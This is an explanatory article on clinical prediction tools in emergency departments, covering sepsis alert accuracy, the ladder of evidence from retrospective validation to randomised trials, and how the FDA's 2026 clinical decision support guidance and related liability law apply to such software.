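# Regulation and liability for clinical prediction tools deployed without prospective trials

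## How prediction tools are used in emergency care, how they err, and what a prospective trial adds

A clinical prediction tool is software that uses a patient's data to estimate their risk of a present or future condition, such as the chance that a feverish patient is developing sepsis or that someone in the waiting room will need intensive care before morning. It is one kind of clinical decision support, which is software that gives health professionals patient-specific information or recommendations. Doctors have long used paper scores for the same purpose, which are simple enough to add up at the bedside. Machine learning tools use dozens or hundreds of measurements, and a hospital's computers can repeat the calculation every hour for every patient. Few of these tools have been tested in a prospective trial, a study planned in advance that compares the care or outcomes of patients treated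 with and without the tool, ideally assigned at random. Hospitals use them anyway, so regulators and courts have to decide what evidence was enough and who is liable when a patient is harmed.

### From past records to an alert

Developers build a tool from the records of patients whose outcomes they already know. They choose the inputs, such as age, pulse and laboratory results, define the outcome, and run an algorithm that searches for the combination of inputs that best separates patients who had the outcome from those who did not. COMPOSER, a neural network that predicts sepsis (a disordered response to infection that damages the patient's own organs), is a useful example because its developers have published most of these steps. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how they trained and checked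 it on 515,720 patients from two American academic medical centres. The University of California San Diego later deployed it in two emergency departments.

Deciding what counts as the outcome is difficult because no field in a hospital record gives the hour at which sepsis began. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) inferred it largely from what staff did, looking for a blood culture and at least four days of intravenous antibiotics, together with a worsening organ-function score. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected would therefore be counted as a patient without sepsis, and that error affects every accuracy figure computed from the data.

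The finished model gives each patient a score, and the software alerts staff when that score passes a threshold somebody has chosen. COMPOSER scores patients hourly and shows its warning when a nurse opens the patient's chart, along with the measurements that contributed most to the score. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but interrupts staff more often. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the illness it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the illness. COMPOSER's developers fixed sensitivity at 80%. On held-back records from their first emergency department, they measured a specificity of 93.5% and a positive predictive value of 20.1%, so about four in five alerts were false.

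That ratio follows from the rarity of sepsis. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 hourly assessments concern a patient who is heading for sepsis (a rate back-calculated from the published figures). The tool correctly flags 16 of the 20 and wrongly flags 6.5% of the other 980, or about 64, so 16 of its 80 alerts (20%) are correct. At the second hospital, specificity was slightly better, at 94.7%, but the positive predictive value was only 13.4%. Halving the rate of sepsis to 10 in 1,000 is enough to explain the lower value, because the tool would then give 8 correct alerts and about 52 false ones.

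Published studies often lead with a different measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. COMPOSER's AUROC was 0.945 in the first emergency department and 0.938 in the second, almost the same, although an alert in the second was a third less likely to be right. AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed rates. If a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it scores at 10% will turn out to have the condition.

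Emergency departments use prediction tools at nearly every stage of a visit. At triage, where a nurse sorts arrivals by urgency, models estimate the risk of death, intensive care or admission from vital signs and the triage note. Other tools screen for one time-critical illness, such as sepsis, stroke or a heart attack in a patient with chest pain. Some monitor patients already under treatment for deterioration, and some forecast admissions so that the hospital can find beds. Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, sorted 20 emergency studies by purpose and counted nine on diagnosis and immediate treatment, seven on risk prediction and four on operations. Deployments are accelerating, but most AI tools in the specialty are still in research, pilot or validation, according to the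 consensus of an American College of Emergency Physicians task force (Dash, Macalalad and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*).

### Five ways care can go wrong

The most obvious error is a missed case, in which the patient is ill and no alert appears. Developers sometimes deliberately accept many misses. One model of psychiatric admission in the review by Saleem and colleagues had a specificity of 98% and a sensitivity of about 11%. An alert from this model is informative, but clinicians can infer very little from the absence of one. A department that had read only the specificity could easily get this wrong.

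Each false alarm does less harm than a missed case, but false alarms are far more common. They lead to unnecessary blood tests and antibiotics, and staff learn to click past warnings. Shashikumar and colleagues found that roughly half of COMPOSER's false alarms concerned patients who showed another sign of trouble within 72 hours, such as needing a ventilator or being at risk of kidney injury. To reduce false alarms, the developers added a step that compares each patient's data with the training records and returns "indeterminate" when they differ too much. With this step, COMPOSER produced 77% to 85% fewer false alarms than simpler models.

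A tool's accuracy can also fall when it moves to a new hospital or as it ages. Another hospital has different patients, orders tests at different times and leaves different gaps in its records. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled 22 studies of the prediction tools that Epic, a large American vendor of electronic records, supplies to hospitals. Every tool's accuracy varied between studies by much more than chance would produce, and the sepsis model did so poorly that it became the standard cautionary example. Accuracy can also fall within one hospital when a tool is put into live use. Saleem and colleagues describe an admission tool whose accuracy fell from 83% to 74% and a triage model whose AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.85.

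A correct alert also helps only if someone acts on it. For TREWS, another sepsis tool, *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that in-hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alerts clinicians acted on within three hours than among those whose alerts went unaddressed. In San Diego, nurses answered more than half of COMPOSER's alerts by choosing to notify a doctor immediately. Boussina and colleagues estimated that a typical 80-year-old man waited 7.7 hours from triage to antibiotics after that answer, compared with 14.5 hours when the nurse chose "no infection suspected". Nurses presumably escalate the patients who look sicker, so neither comparison cleanly measures the effect of a prompt response.

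Last, staff may follow a wrong output because of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice or to miss what it did not flag. A doctor may treat for sepsis because the alert fired and overlook a clot in the lung, or a low score may reassure a nurse who would otherwise have worried about a grey, confused patient. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that missing measurements alone can produce a low score. They also argue that COMPOSER's negative predictive value, the share of unflagged assessments that were free of sepsis, eases the concern because it exceeded 99% in emergency departments. That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because where 98% of assessments are free of sepsis, software that never alerted would have a negative predictive value of 98%. Displaying reasons beside the score does not necessarily help either, because, as Saleem and colleagues note, a plausible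 explanation can raise a clinician's confidence whether or not the prediction is sound.

### The ladder of evidence

Accuracy figures can show a tool's missed cases, false alarms and decline in performance over time, but not whether staff using the tool will ignore a correct alert or obey a wrong one. Researchers therefore use a series of study designs that provide progressively stronger evidence, and they have taken COMPOSER through most of the series.

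Retrospective validation, the lowest level of evidence, tests a model on records of patients already treated. The COMPOSER team trained their model on 80% of the patients at their first hospital and tested it on the remaining 20%, then tested it again on later patients, from August 2019 to February 2020. In that later test, the AUROC in the emergency department was 0.940. Such results show that the model can find a pattern in the records, but they provide little evidence of how it would perform in a working department, where data arrive late, incomplete and full of errors.

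External validation tests the model again at a hospital whose data were not used in training. In COMPOSER's external validation, the AUROC held up but the positive predictive value dropped to 13.4%. A good result makes it unlikely that the model has only learned patterns specific to one hospital, but other hospitals still can't assume their false-alarm rate will be the same as the validation hospital's.

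In a silent run, the hospital runs the model on live patients but hides the output from the staff treating them. Physicians in San Diego reviewed COMPOSER's outputs in real time and judged whether the alerts were accurate and useful, and the team adjusted the algorithm in response. A silent run lets the hospital find broken data feeds, badly timed alerts and the volume of warnings before any of it reaches a nurse. It cannot show benefit or automation bias, because nobody treating the patient sees the score. Because the team adjusted the algorithm, the accuracy figures from 2021 describe a slightly different product from the one that went live.

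A prospective observational study enrols patients as they arrive and measures a tool's accuracy, without testing whether using the tool helps them. The word "prospective" often misleads readers because it refers only to when researchers collect the data. The TREWS cohort is an example. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that it included 590,736 monitored patients in five hospitals, and that the analysis covered 6,877 whose sepsis the alert had identified before they received antibiotics. The researchers compared these 6,877 patients by how staff responded to the alert. No group was treated without the tool, so the study can't show what would have happened if the hospitals had never installed it.

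A before-and-after study compares outcomes once a tool is in use with outcomes before it was introduced. Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 patients with sepsis in the 705 days before COMPOSER went live with 1,152 in the 145 days after. Mortality with the tool was 9.5%, against the 11.4% they would have expected without it, a fall of 1.9 percentage points. The share of patients who received all the recommended sepsis treatments rose by five points. These results are encouraging, but more than half of the estimated fall in mortality depends on a statistical forecast. Mortality in the earlier period was 10.3%, so the observed fall was 0.8 points. The other 1.1 points come from the forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. That forecast is defensible, because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter. Mortality fell significantly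 at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no comparison department without the tool during the same months, and it did not examine how the alerts affected patients who turned out not to have sepsis. Boussina and colleagues say that the design does not allow definitive causal conclusions, and they call for randomised trials.

San Diego has since replaced COMPOSER with a version that adds a large language model to read clinical notes when the original score is uncertain. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), a conference abstract, evaluates the change with another before-and-after comparison. The share of alerts that clinicians marked "no infection suspected" fell from 25–30% to 18–22%, and the time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The drop in marked alerts shows that clinicians agreed with the tool more often,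 but it does not show whether patients did better.

A randomised trial assigns the tool by chance, so the comparison group provides an estimate of what would have happened without it. Researchers often randomise whole hospitals or departments rather than individual patients (a cluster-randomised trial), because a doctor who has learned from alerts on one patient will treat the next one differently. A few randomised trials have tested sepsis alerts. The same internal-medicine review describes a single-centre trial of 598 emergency patients in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours and raised the median number of days alive and out of hospital in the first 28 days from 22.5 to 24.1. The trial cannot separate the effect of the alert from that of involving the pharmacist. In a Thai cluster-randomised trial, 68.4%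 of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, against 60.1% in the comparison group, but the median time to antibiotics was only four minutes shorter.

The chest-pain trial RAPIDx AI shows best why it matters to measure patient outcomes. It tested a tool that helps doctors interpret troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, to distinguish a heart attack from other kinds of injury. The European Society of Cardiology's *AI to support heart attack diagnosis in the emergency department* puts enrolment at 14,131 patients. Medicom's *RAPIDxAI can AI augmented chest pain assessment improve cardiovascular outcomes*, a conference report, lists 3,029 participants from 12 Australian hospitals in the randomised comparison. According to the American College of Cardiology's *Re-engineering the Clinical Approach to Suspected Cardiac Chest Pain Assessment* (2024), patients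 with raised troponin received more evidence-based care where doctors had the tool, and adverse events did not increase. However, cardiovascular outcomes at six months were no better, so the tool would have looked successful if the hospitals had measured only what doctors did.

Trials have limits too, because each one tests a single version of a tool, with one threshold and one way of presenting the alert, in hospitals that volunteered, and a later buyer may change all of these. Weaker evidence can also be useful. In the letter *From AUC to Action*, Kshatri (2026) argues that a better AUROC should not be the goal and cites a meta-analysis of 22 studies and 19,580 emergency patients in which sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. This evidence leans towards benefit from sepsis alerts as a class, but it does not establish whether a given product is beneficial at a given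 hospital.

### What the 2026 reviews counted

Estimates of how many emergency tools get beyond the early stages of evaluation depend on who is counting and which studies they include. Saleem and colleagues found 23 studies published between January 2015 and February 2025, and 20 of them reported some form of evaluation. Eight of the 20 (40%) involved live or prospective use, seven relied on retrospective validation alone, four studied clinicians' perceptions, two looked at a tool after deployment and one used a simulation. Some studies fell into more than one group. The 40% probably overstates how often tools reach live or prospective use, because the review included only studies concerned with implementation. Live use also does not guarantee benefit. One heart-attack tool in the group shortened the time to treatment without significantly reducing major cardiac events over the following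 year. Only three of the 20 studies described any arrangement for updating the model.

The evidence for triage tools looks worse. Mohamed, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included 14 studies, all retrospective. Five had external validation, three reported calibration, and one showed an improvement in care, with fewer missed electrocardiograms. However, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence–Based Nursing Interventions for Chronic Illness Care*, a review of reviews, lists a 2025 South Korean review of emergency triage that found seven prospective studies, five of them randomised, with between 146 and 17,072 patients. The two triage review teams searched different databases over different years, and Mohamed and colleagues made at least one counting error, since their risk-of-bias ratings add up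 to 15 for 14 studies. Randomised trials of triage tools are probably few and easy to miss.

The pattern is similar for software that predicts crowding and patient flow. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies, most of them retrospective and from a single site. They found that researchers rarely evaluated prospective implementation or direct effects on care. In *The Use of Machine Learning in Emergency Care Units*, Nkhwashu, Ofusori and colleagues (2026) reviewed 27 studies but reported little about benefit, because they searched the computing, engineering and mathematics literature and asked mainly which algorithms people use. Sepsis is the best-studied use, but *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 emergency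 studies had measured real-world outcomes. These were a before-and-after study, a prospective cohort study and a randomised trial.

### Two bodies of law

Device regulation determines whether a company may sell a product for a stated purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices in the United States, and the United Kingdom has its own regulator. In the European Union, manufacturers must show that their products conform with the Medical Device Regulation, and most diagnostic and triage software requires the involvement of an independent assessor. Much depends on a product's intended use, which is what the maker says or shows it is for. Regulators require evidence in proportion to the risk, but not necessarily a prospective trial. Some prediction software falls outside device law. Saleem and colleagues stress that authorisation shows a product met the applicable standard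 at the time. It does not certify how the tool performs in a particular department or relieve the clinician of the duty of care.

Liability law determines who pays when a patient is harmed, and a claim is usually for either negligence or product liability. In negligence, the patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by falling below the standard of care (the conduct the law expects of a reasonable professional in the same circumstances), and thereby caused an injury that the law compensates. If a sepsis tool gives no alert and the patient dies, the doctor's duty will not be in dispute. The dispute will be over whether a reasonable doctor would have relied on the lack of an alert, and whether earlier antibiotics would have saved the patient. A product liability claim is brought against the maker or seller and depends on whether the product was defective. American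 courts generally distinguish manufacturing flaws, unsafe designs and inadequate warnings, while under European law a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Software seldom has manufacturing flaws in the ordinary sense, so disputes over a prediction tool are more likely to concern its design, such as training data from patients unlike those it is later used on, or its warnings, such as a failure to tell hospitals how often the alerts are wrong.

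## Deciding whether a tool is a medical device under US law

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it for the diagnosis, treatment, prevention, cure or mitigation of a disease. Most tools that estimate an emergency patient's risk fit that definition. Congress narrowed the definition in December 2016, when the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o) to the older statute and excluded five kinds of software. One of them, in section 520(o)(1)(E), is clinical decision support that meets four criteria, known as non-device CDS. If the software fails any one of the criteria, it remains a device, and its maker must follow the FDA's device rules, which often include review before sale, unless the FDA has announced that it will not enforce them.

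The test applies to each function of a program separately. One electronic record can contain a drug-interaction warning, which is normally not a device, and a sepsis alarm, which is. The government can also bring an exempt function back under device law if it finds, after notice and public comment, that the function is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

The FDA explains how it interprets the criteria in guidance. It published drafts in 2017 and 2019, a final version in September 2022, and a revision on 6 January 2026. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), replaced that revision on 29 January. The only correction it lists is the removal of leftover references to time-critical decisions from the discussion of criterion 3.

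### The four criteria

Criterion 1 excludes from the exemption any software meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory instrument, or a pattern or signal from a "signal acquisition system", such as the leads of an electrocardiogram (ECG). Software that analyses the radiologist's written report of a chest X-ray meets Criterion 1 because the report is already medical information, but software that analyses the X-ray itself does not. Similarly, a tool may use a potassium result from the chart, but software that converts an analyser's electrical response into that result is a device.

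Repeated measurements cause the most difficulty in an emergency department. The FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements", but accepts that routine vital signs from separate clinical encounters generally are not one. It describes a continuum between single and continuous sampling, so readers have to infer the boundary from its examples. Hourly oxygen and pulse readings are a pattern, as are troponin results over 24 hours when software uses them to estimate the size of a heart attack. A hospital patient's daily blood chemistry is not a pattern. Daily heart rate and oxygen readings from a patient with heart failure apparently aren't either, because the FDA tells readers to assume that an example passes any criterion it does not mention, and for this tool it mentions only criteria 3 and 4. Emergency staff often repeat vital signs every hour and troponin within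 a few hours, so a tool that analyses the trend could fail criterion 1 even though every number comes from the chart.

Criterion 2 requires the inputs to be medical information about the patient, or other medical information such as practice guidelines and published studies. In 2022 the FDA mainly considered whether clinicians would normally discuss the information in a conversation about the patient's care. Since January 2026, information that they do not usually discuss can also qualify if "well-understood and accepted sources" support its relevance. Machine learning tools can have difficulty meeting this requirement, because an algorithm selects whatever inputs predict the outcome, whether or not anyone has established why they do. For example, the FDA says it would regulate a heart-risk score as a device if the score added genetic variants of no established relevance. A sepsis model that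 uses the hour at which a doctor ordered a test might be regulated for the same reason, although none of the FDA's examples covers that kind of input.

Criterion 3 requires the software to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Nurses, physician assistants and technologists count as health professionals, but patients and their relatives do not. The FDA accepts a list of possible diagnoses or treatments, ranked or unranked, but not a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive", because it does not regard the latter as support for the professional's own decision. Prediction tools may not meet this criterion because they usually output one number about one condition.

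Under criterion 4, the maker must intend for professionals to be able to independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the inputs, how the algorithm was developed and the results of validation studies. The output should also identify missing or unexpected data for the patient. One FDA example is a tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It is a device because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it took from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables influenced the recommendation.

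Software built on a complex model can still meet criterion 4. In the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March 2026, an official said that software using a large language model may do so if it gives professionals enough to review. This is relevant to products like San Diego's language-model successor to COMPOSER. The FDA is still deciding what to require of such products when they are devices. It published a discussion paper on generative AI devices in August 2026, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists draft guidance on generative AI among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

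None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy or requires a trial. Criterion 4 comes closest, but it requires disclosure, and a maker could largely satisfy it by honestly reporting mediocre results.

### What changed in January 2026

The 2022 guidance made almost every clinical prediction tool a device. The FDA stated, in the text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, that software giving a "risk probability or risk score for a specific disease or condition" fails criterion 3 because it provides a specific output. It also treated urgency as a reason to fail the criterion, because it considered that a time-critical alarm directs a professional instead of supporting one. Ropes & Gray's *Is Your Clinical Decision Support Software a Medical Device* (2022) described both limits as new. The law firm Akin Gump, in *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*, judged that the FDA had significantly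 narrowed the exemption since its 2019 draft.

In January 2026 the FDA deleted the statement about risk scores, but it did not say that risk scores meet criterion 3, and a specific output still fails it. Instead, the FDA announced enforcement discretion for software that offers a single recommendation. It does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria. At the March briefing, someone asked whether a tool that gives a single risk score is a non-device or a device under enforcement discretion. Aneesh Deoras, answering for the FDA, said the agency would exercise discretion "where providing a single risk score is clinically appropriate".

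A risk score that benefits from this policy is therefore still legally a device, and its maker is relying on the FDA's choice not to act. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the policy has the same practical result for developers as an exemption, but that the FDA can still withdraw it. Withdrawal does not look imminent, since the FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, was still emphasising innovation in August, after a change of leadership since January.

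The policy's key phrase, "clinically appropriate", is also unclear. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA left it undefined, and the agency's examples use it in two senses. A single answer from a tool that suggests diagnoses is appropriate when the alternatives are highly improbable, which depends on the patient. A single risk score seems to be appropriate simply because one number is a sensible way to express a risk. Most prediction tools that passed the other criteria would qualify under this second, broader sense. Under the first, a tool might qualify for one patient and not for the next, which would make the rule unworkable for deciding what a company may sell.

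The other main change concerns urgency, which the 2022 guidance considered under both criterion 3 and criterion 4. Danielle Faruq, presenting for the FDA in March, said that it was now a consideration only for criterion 4, though several of the FDA's examples still describe an urgent tool as failing both. Urgency's place under criterion 4 matters because enforcement discretion excuses only a failure of criterion 3. A stroke alarm with a single output cannot benefit, however clearly it presents that output, because its urgency means it also fails criterion 4.

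The FDA reasons that a professional who must act quickly is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the advice, and that automation bias increases in urgent situations. The argument is plausible for a nurse with a full waiting room, but the FDA cites thin evidence for it, a single paper on automation bias that M.L. Cummings presented at an aerospace conference in 2004. The FDA also does not say how soon a decision must be made to count as time-critical. The National Law Review pointed out that the 2022 guidance lacked this definition, and the 2026 version still lacks it.

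### The FDA's emergency examples

Several of the FDA's worked examples could apply to an emergency department. The codes below are the FDA's numbering for software that remains a device. The two cardiovascular scores come from its discussion of enforcement discretion.

| What the software does | Criteria it fails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses patient information to detect a life-threatening condition such as stroke or sepsis, and sounds an alarm (C.11) | 3 and 4 | Device |
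| Identifies a possible heart attack from reported ECG findings and cardiac enzyme results (C.22) | 3 and 4 | Device |
| Detects deterioration from hourly oxygen and pulse readings, and alerts staff (C.24) | 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Device |
| Indicates whether to transfer a stroke patient, from the radiologist's findings and admission data (C.27) | 3 and 4 | Device |
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | 3 | Enforcement discretion |
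| Predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours from the same data | 3 and 4 | Device |

The heart-attack and stroke-transfer tools use findings that someone has already reported, not the ECG trace or brain scan itself, so they pass criteria 1 and 2. They are still devices. A vendor's assurance that its product "only uses chart data" therefore does little to show that the product isn't a device.

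The two cardiovascular scores differ only in how far ahead they predict, but this does not mean that a prediction within 24 hours is always a device or that a longer-range one never is. At the March briefing, Deoras said that the 24-hour score fails because the professional's decision is time-critical, and that other tools that warn of harm within 24 hours will not necessarily fail. The time available for the decision is therefore what counts, and the prediction window is only a clue to it.

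Other pairs of examples follow the same logic. The FDA would exercise discretion over software that assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a care pathway, but not over software that does this for acute back pain after an injury, where someone may have to intervene immediately. It would also exercise discretion over a score that predicts the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, when doctors use it to plan before the operation. But it would regulate a score that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements and prompts staff to escalate care immediately.

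The FDA can also treat a decision as time-critical when the patient is at home rather than in an emergency department. The heart-failure tool mentioned earlier predicts hospital admission from daily readings, and the FDA classes it as supporting time-critical decisions even though it gives no prediction window.

### Four tools worked through the test

A sepsis alert that uses chart data is the easiest of the four to classify. It probably passes criterion 1 if it uses individual laboratory results and occasional vital signs, but is more likely to fail if it analyses hourly readings. It passes criterion 2 if its inputs have an accepted connection with sepsis. It fails criterion 3 because it points to one diagnosis, and criterion 4 because staff must act soon. The FDA's example C.11 describes almost exactly this product, so it is a device. Some hospitals nevertheless use sepsis alerts that the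 FDA has never cleared.

Redesigning the display, for example by replacing the alarm with a score on a dashboard, would probably not change whether a sepsis tool is a device. The maker could cite Deoras's statement that an alert is not automatically a device, but he directed makers to the same question under criterion 4, which is whether the professional has enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. The case for a sepsis tool is that it prompts earlier treatment, so its maker would struggle to argue to the FDA that the decision is not urgent.

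The next tool suggests a triage level from 1 to 5 to the nurse who receives patients. Its inputs are the patient's age, complaint and first set of vital signs, so it easily meets criteria 1 and 2. Criterion 3 is harder to apply because a triage level sets the order in which patients are seen, which is not diagnosis or treatment in the ordinary sense. The maker might argue that the tool therefore gives no specific diagnostic or treatment output, but this argument could place the tool outside the exemption, which covers only recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The FDA calls the stroke-transfer tool a triage algorithm, and its handling of that tool suggests that it would regard the level as a specific output. Showing the nurse two or three possible levels in order of likelihood would help with criterion 3.

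It would not help with criterion 4, which probably decides the case. The maker has a respectable argument on that criterion too, because the nurse has just collected every fact the tool uses and might need only seconds to check its reasoning. Deoras also said that an acute-care setting does not by itself make software a device. But the tool's suggestion matters most for the sickest patients, whom the nurse has the least time to think about, and the FDA's concern about automation bias applies directly to them. None of the FDA's examples covers a general triage tool. It is safer to assume that the tool is a device, but a well-advised company could conclude in good faith that it is not.

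To decide whether a patient with chest pain can go home that night, a doctor might use a score that estimates the risk of a serious cardiac event within 30 days. If the inputs are age, medical history, a reported ECG finding and one troponin result, the score meets criteria 1 and 2. If it calculates the change between two troponin results, the FDA might call that a pattern, as it does in the example that uses 24 hours of readings. The score fails criterion 3 because it gives one number about one kind of outcome, but the FDA applies enforcement discretion to this sort of failure, and the score closely resembles the agency's long-term cardiovascular example.

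Criterion 4 could go either way, because the doctor uses a prediction about the next month to make a decision that night. In the maker's favour, a patient whom the doctor is thinking of discharging is usually stable, and the doctor can take 15 minutes to look at the inputs. But some of the events a 30-day score predicts will be heart attacks that have already begun, which brings the tool close to C.22. A falsely low score could lead the doctor to send such a patient home. Much will depend on intended use, which a hospital can judge from the sales material as well as the label. A company that sells the score for planning outpatient follow-up has a good claim to enforcement discretion. One that advertises it as a way to identify chest-pain patients who can leave the emergency department is probably selling a device that needs FDA review.

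Last, an admission forecast estimates for the bed manager how many of the patients now in the department will need a bed by midnight. It is almost certainly not a device, because section 520(o)(1)(A), which the FDA's *Changes to Existing Medical Software Policies* (2019) reproduces, excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility, and the statutory list of examples includes "admissions" and "business analytics". The forecast would not fit the separate exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E), because it makes no recommendation to a health professional about anyone's care and so does not meet criterion 3. Criterion 4 does not apply for the same reason, and criteria 1 and 2 would raise a problem only if the forecast used images or continuous monitoring.

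That could change if the hospital showed the same calculation to the emergency doctor, for example as "87% likely to need admission" beside a patient's name. The number might then influence whether the doctor admits the patient, which would make the administrative exclusion doubtful. The FDA draws a similar line for laboratory software. A system that manages the laboratory's work is not a device, but a function that analyses device data to flag an abnormal result still is. The displayed percentage would have to be assessed against the four criteria as a single risk score, and enforcement discretion would depend on how urgently the doctor had to decide.

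### Objections from both sides

Critics argue that the FDA has claimed more authority than Congress gave it. On 6 February 2023 the CDS Coalition, whose members include software developers, clinical societies, health care providers and patient groups, petitioned the agency to withdraw the 2022 guidance. Healthcare IT News' *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* reports that the coalition claims the guidance goes beyond the statutory definition. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the coalition also accused the FDA of trying to regulate clinical practice, which is outside its powers. BioWorld's *EBG's Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* describes how the coalition's lawyer, Bradley Merrill Thompson, had already attacked the time-critical test as an addition to the statute. The law firm Cooley (2023) noted more mildly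 that the guidance included parameters the statute does not specifically set out. Barbara Evans, a law professor at the University of Florida, filed another petition, arguing that the guidance disregards the First Amendment's protection of speech.

Companies disagreed about the 2022 guidance. MedTech Dive reported that some found it helpfully clear, including Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis detection software. According to the same report, the coalition wanted permission for software to recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, and an assurance that urgency would not automatically make a product a device. In 2026 the FDA granted much of the first request in practice, through enforcement discretion, but little of the second.

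The critics have a strong argument on criterion 3. The statute refers to "supporting or providing recommendations", which can reasonably include software that gives only one. The FDA has avoided answering them by declining to enforce the rule while keeping its interpretation. Its position on urgency is better than it was in 2022. Criterion 4 concerns a professional's ability to review the basis of advice, and someone with no time cannot review it in any useful sense. A critic can reply that the statutory test is what the maker intends the software to enable, and that Congress did not mention time. Both readings are reasonable, and the critic's would free many emergency tools from device law.

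Other critics worry that the FDA now regulates too little. Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who advise companies on FDA rules, agree that the agency has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they question whether it has put innovation ahead of patient safety. They warn that software that produces risk scores or likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated it. They also found it unusual that the FDA made such substantial changes without inviting public comment. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, had presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

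Their concern points to a weakness in the 2026 policy, because urgency is a poor measure of how much harm an error can do. A transplant team might have weeks to consider a patient's predicted one-year mortality, but that time will not help them much if the score is badly calibrated, since they cannot detect poor calibration by examining one patient's inputs. They would need to compare predictions with outcomes across many patients, and the FDA does not check before sale that anyone has done so. A wrong score could keep the patient from getting a transplant. The FDA's approach protects against hasty reliance on software, but it largely leaves hospitals to guard against inaccurate scores that clinicians have time to consider.

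A court may eventually have to choose between these readings. The FDA describes its guidance as its current thinking, which creates no legal rights and does not bind the agency or the public. Judges may find the FDA's reasoning persuasive, but they decide for themselves what the statute means. A judge could therefore read section 520(o)(1)(E) more strictly than the guidance does, or agree with a company that departed from it. Until a court rules, a maker can file a 513(g) request asking the FDA to determine whether its product is a device, and a hospital considering the product can ask to see the reply.

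## Tools that hospitals build themselves or use without FDA review

Hospitals have used many sepsis alerts as general decision support without FDA review, even though the FDA's guidance would class them as devices, as MedCity News (2026) noted when the agency cleared one of them. The alerts have gone unreviewed partly for legal reasons and partly because the FDA has rarely insisted on review.

If a software product is a device, the duty to seek permission to market it falls on a particular person or organization. The usual permission is 510(k) clearance, which allows a company to market a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The Act requires it of anyone who must register with the FDA as a device maker and plans to distribute a device commercially. FDA regulations define a manufacturer broadly, as anyone who designs, makes, assembles or processes a finished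 device, so a hospital can be one. The FDA set a precedent in 2000, when it began holding hospitals that reprocess single-use devices to the same requirements as the original manufacturers.

### What section 1006 protects

Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 USC 396) bars the FDA from using the Act to interfere with a practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device to a patient, for any condition, within a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship. This protection is narrower than the general principle a hospital might cite, that the FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. The FDA keeps its existing powers over sale, distribution and labelling, and companies still may not promote unapproved uses.

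For prediction tools, the most important words in section 1006 are "legally marketed." A doctor may use a cleared sepsis tool on a patient whom the label does not cover. If a tool needed clearance and never got it, it is not legally marketed, and section 1006 does not protect its use. The section also concerns a practitioner's decision about a patient and does not mention a hospital's decision to run software on all its patients.

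Within those limits, the protection has been strong. In 2021 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down an FDA ban on using electric shock devices to treat self-injury. The court held that the FDA could not ban one use of a device that remained legal for other purposes, because doing so would interfere with medical practice. Congress changed the law the following year to let the FDA ban a device for a particular use.

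### Models a hospital builds for its own patients

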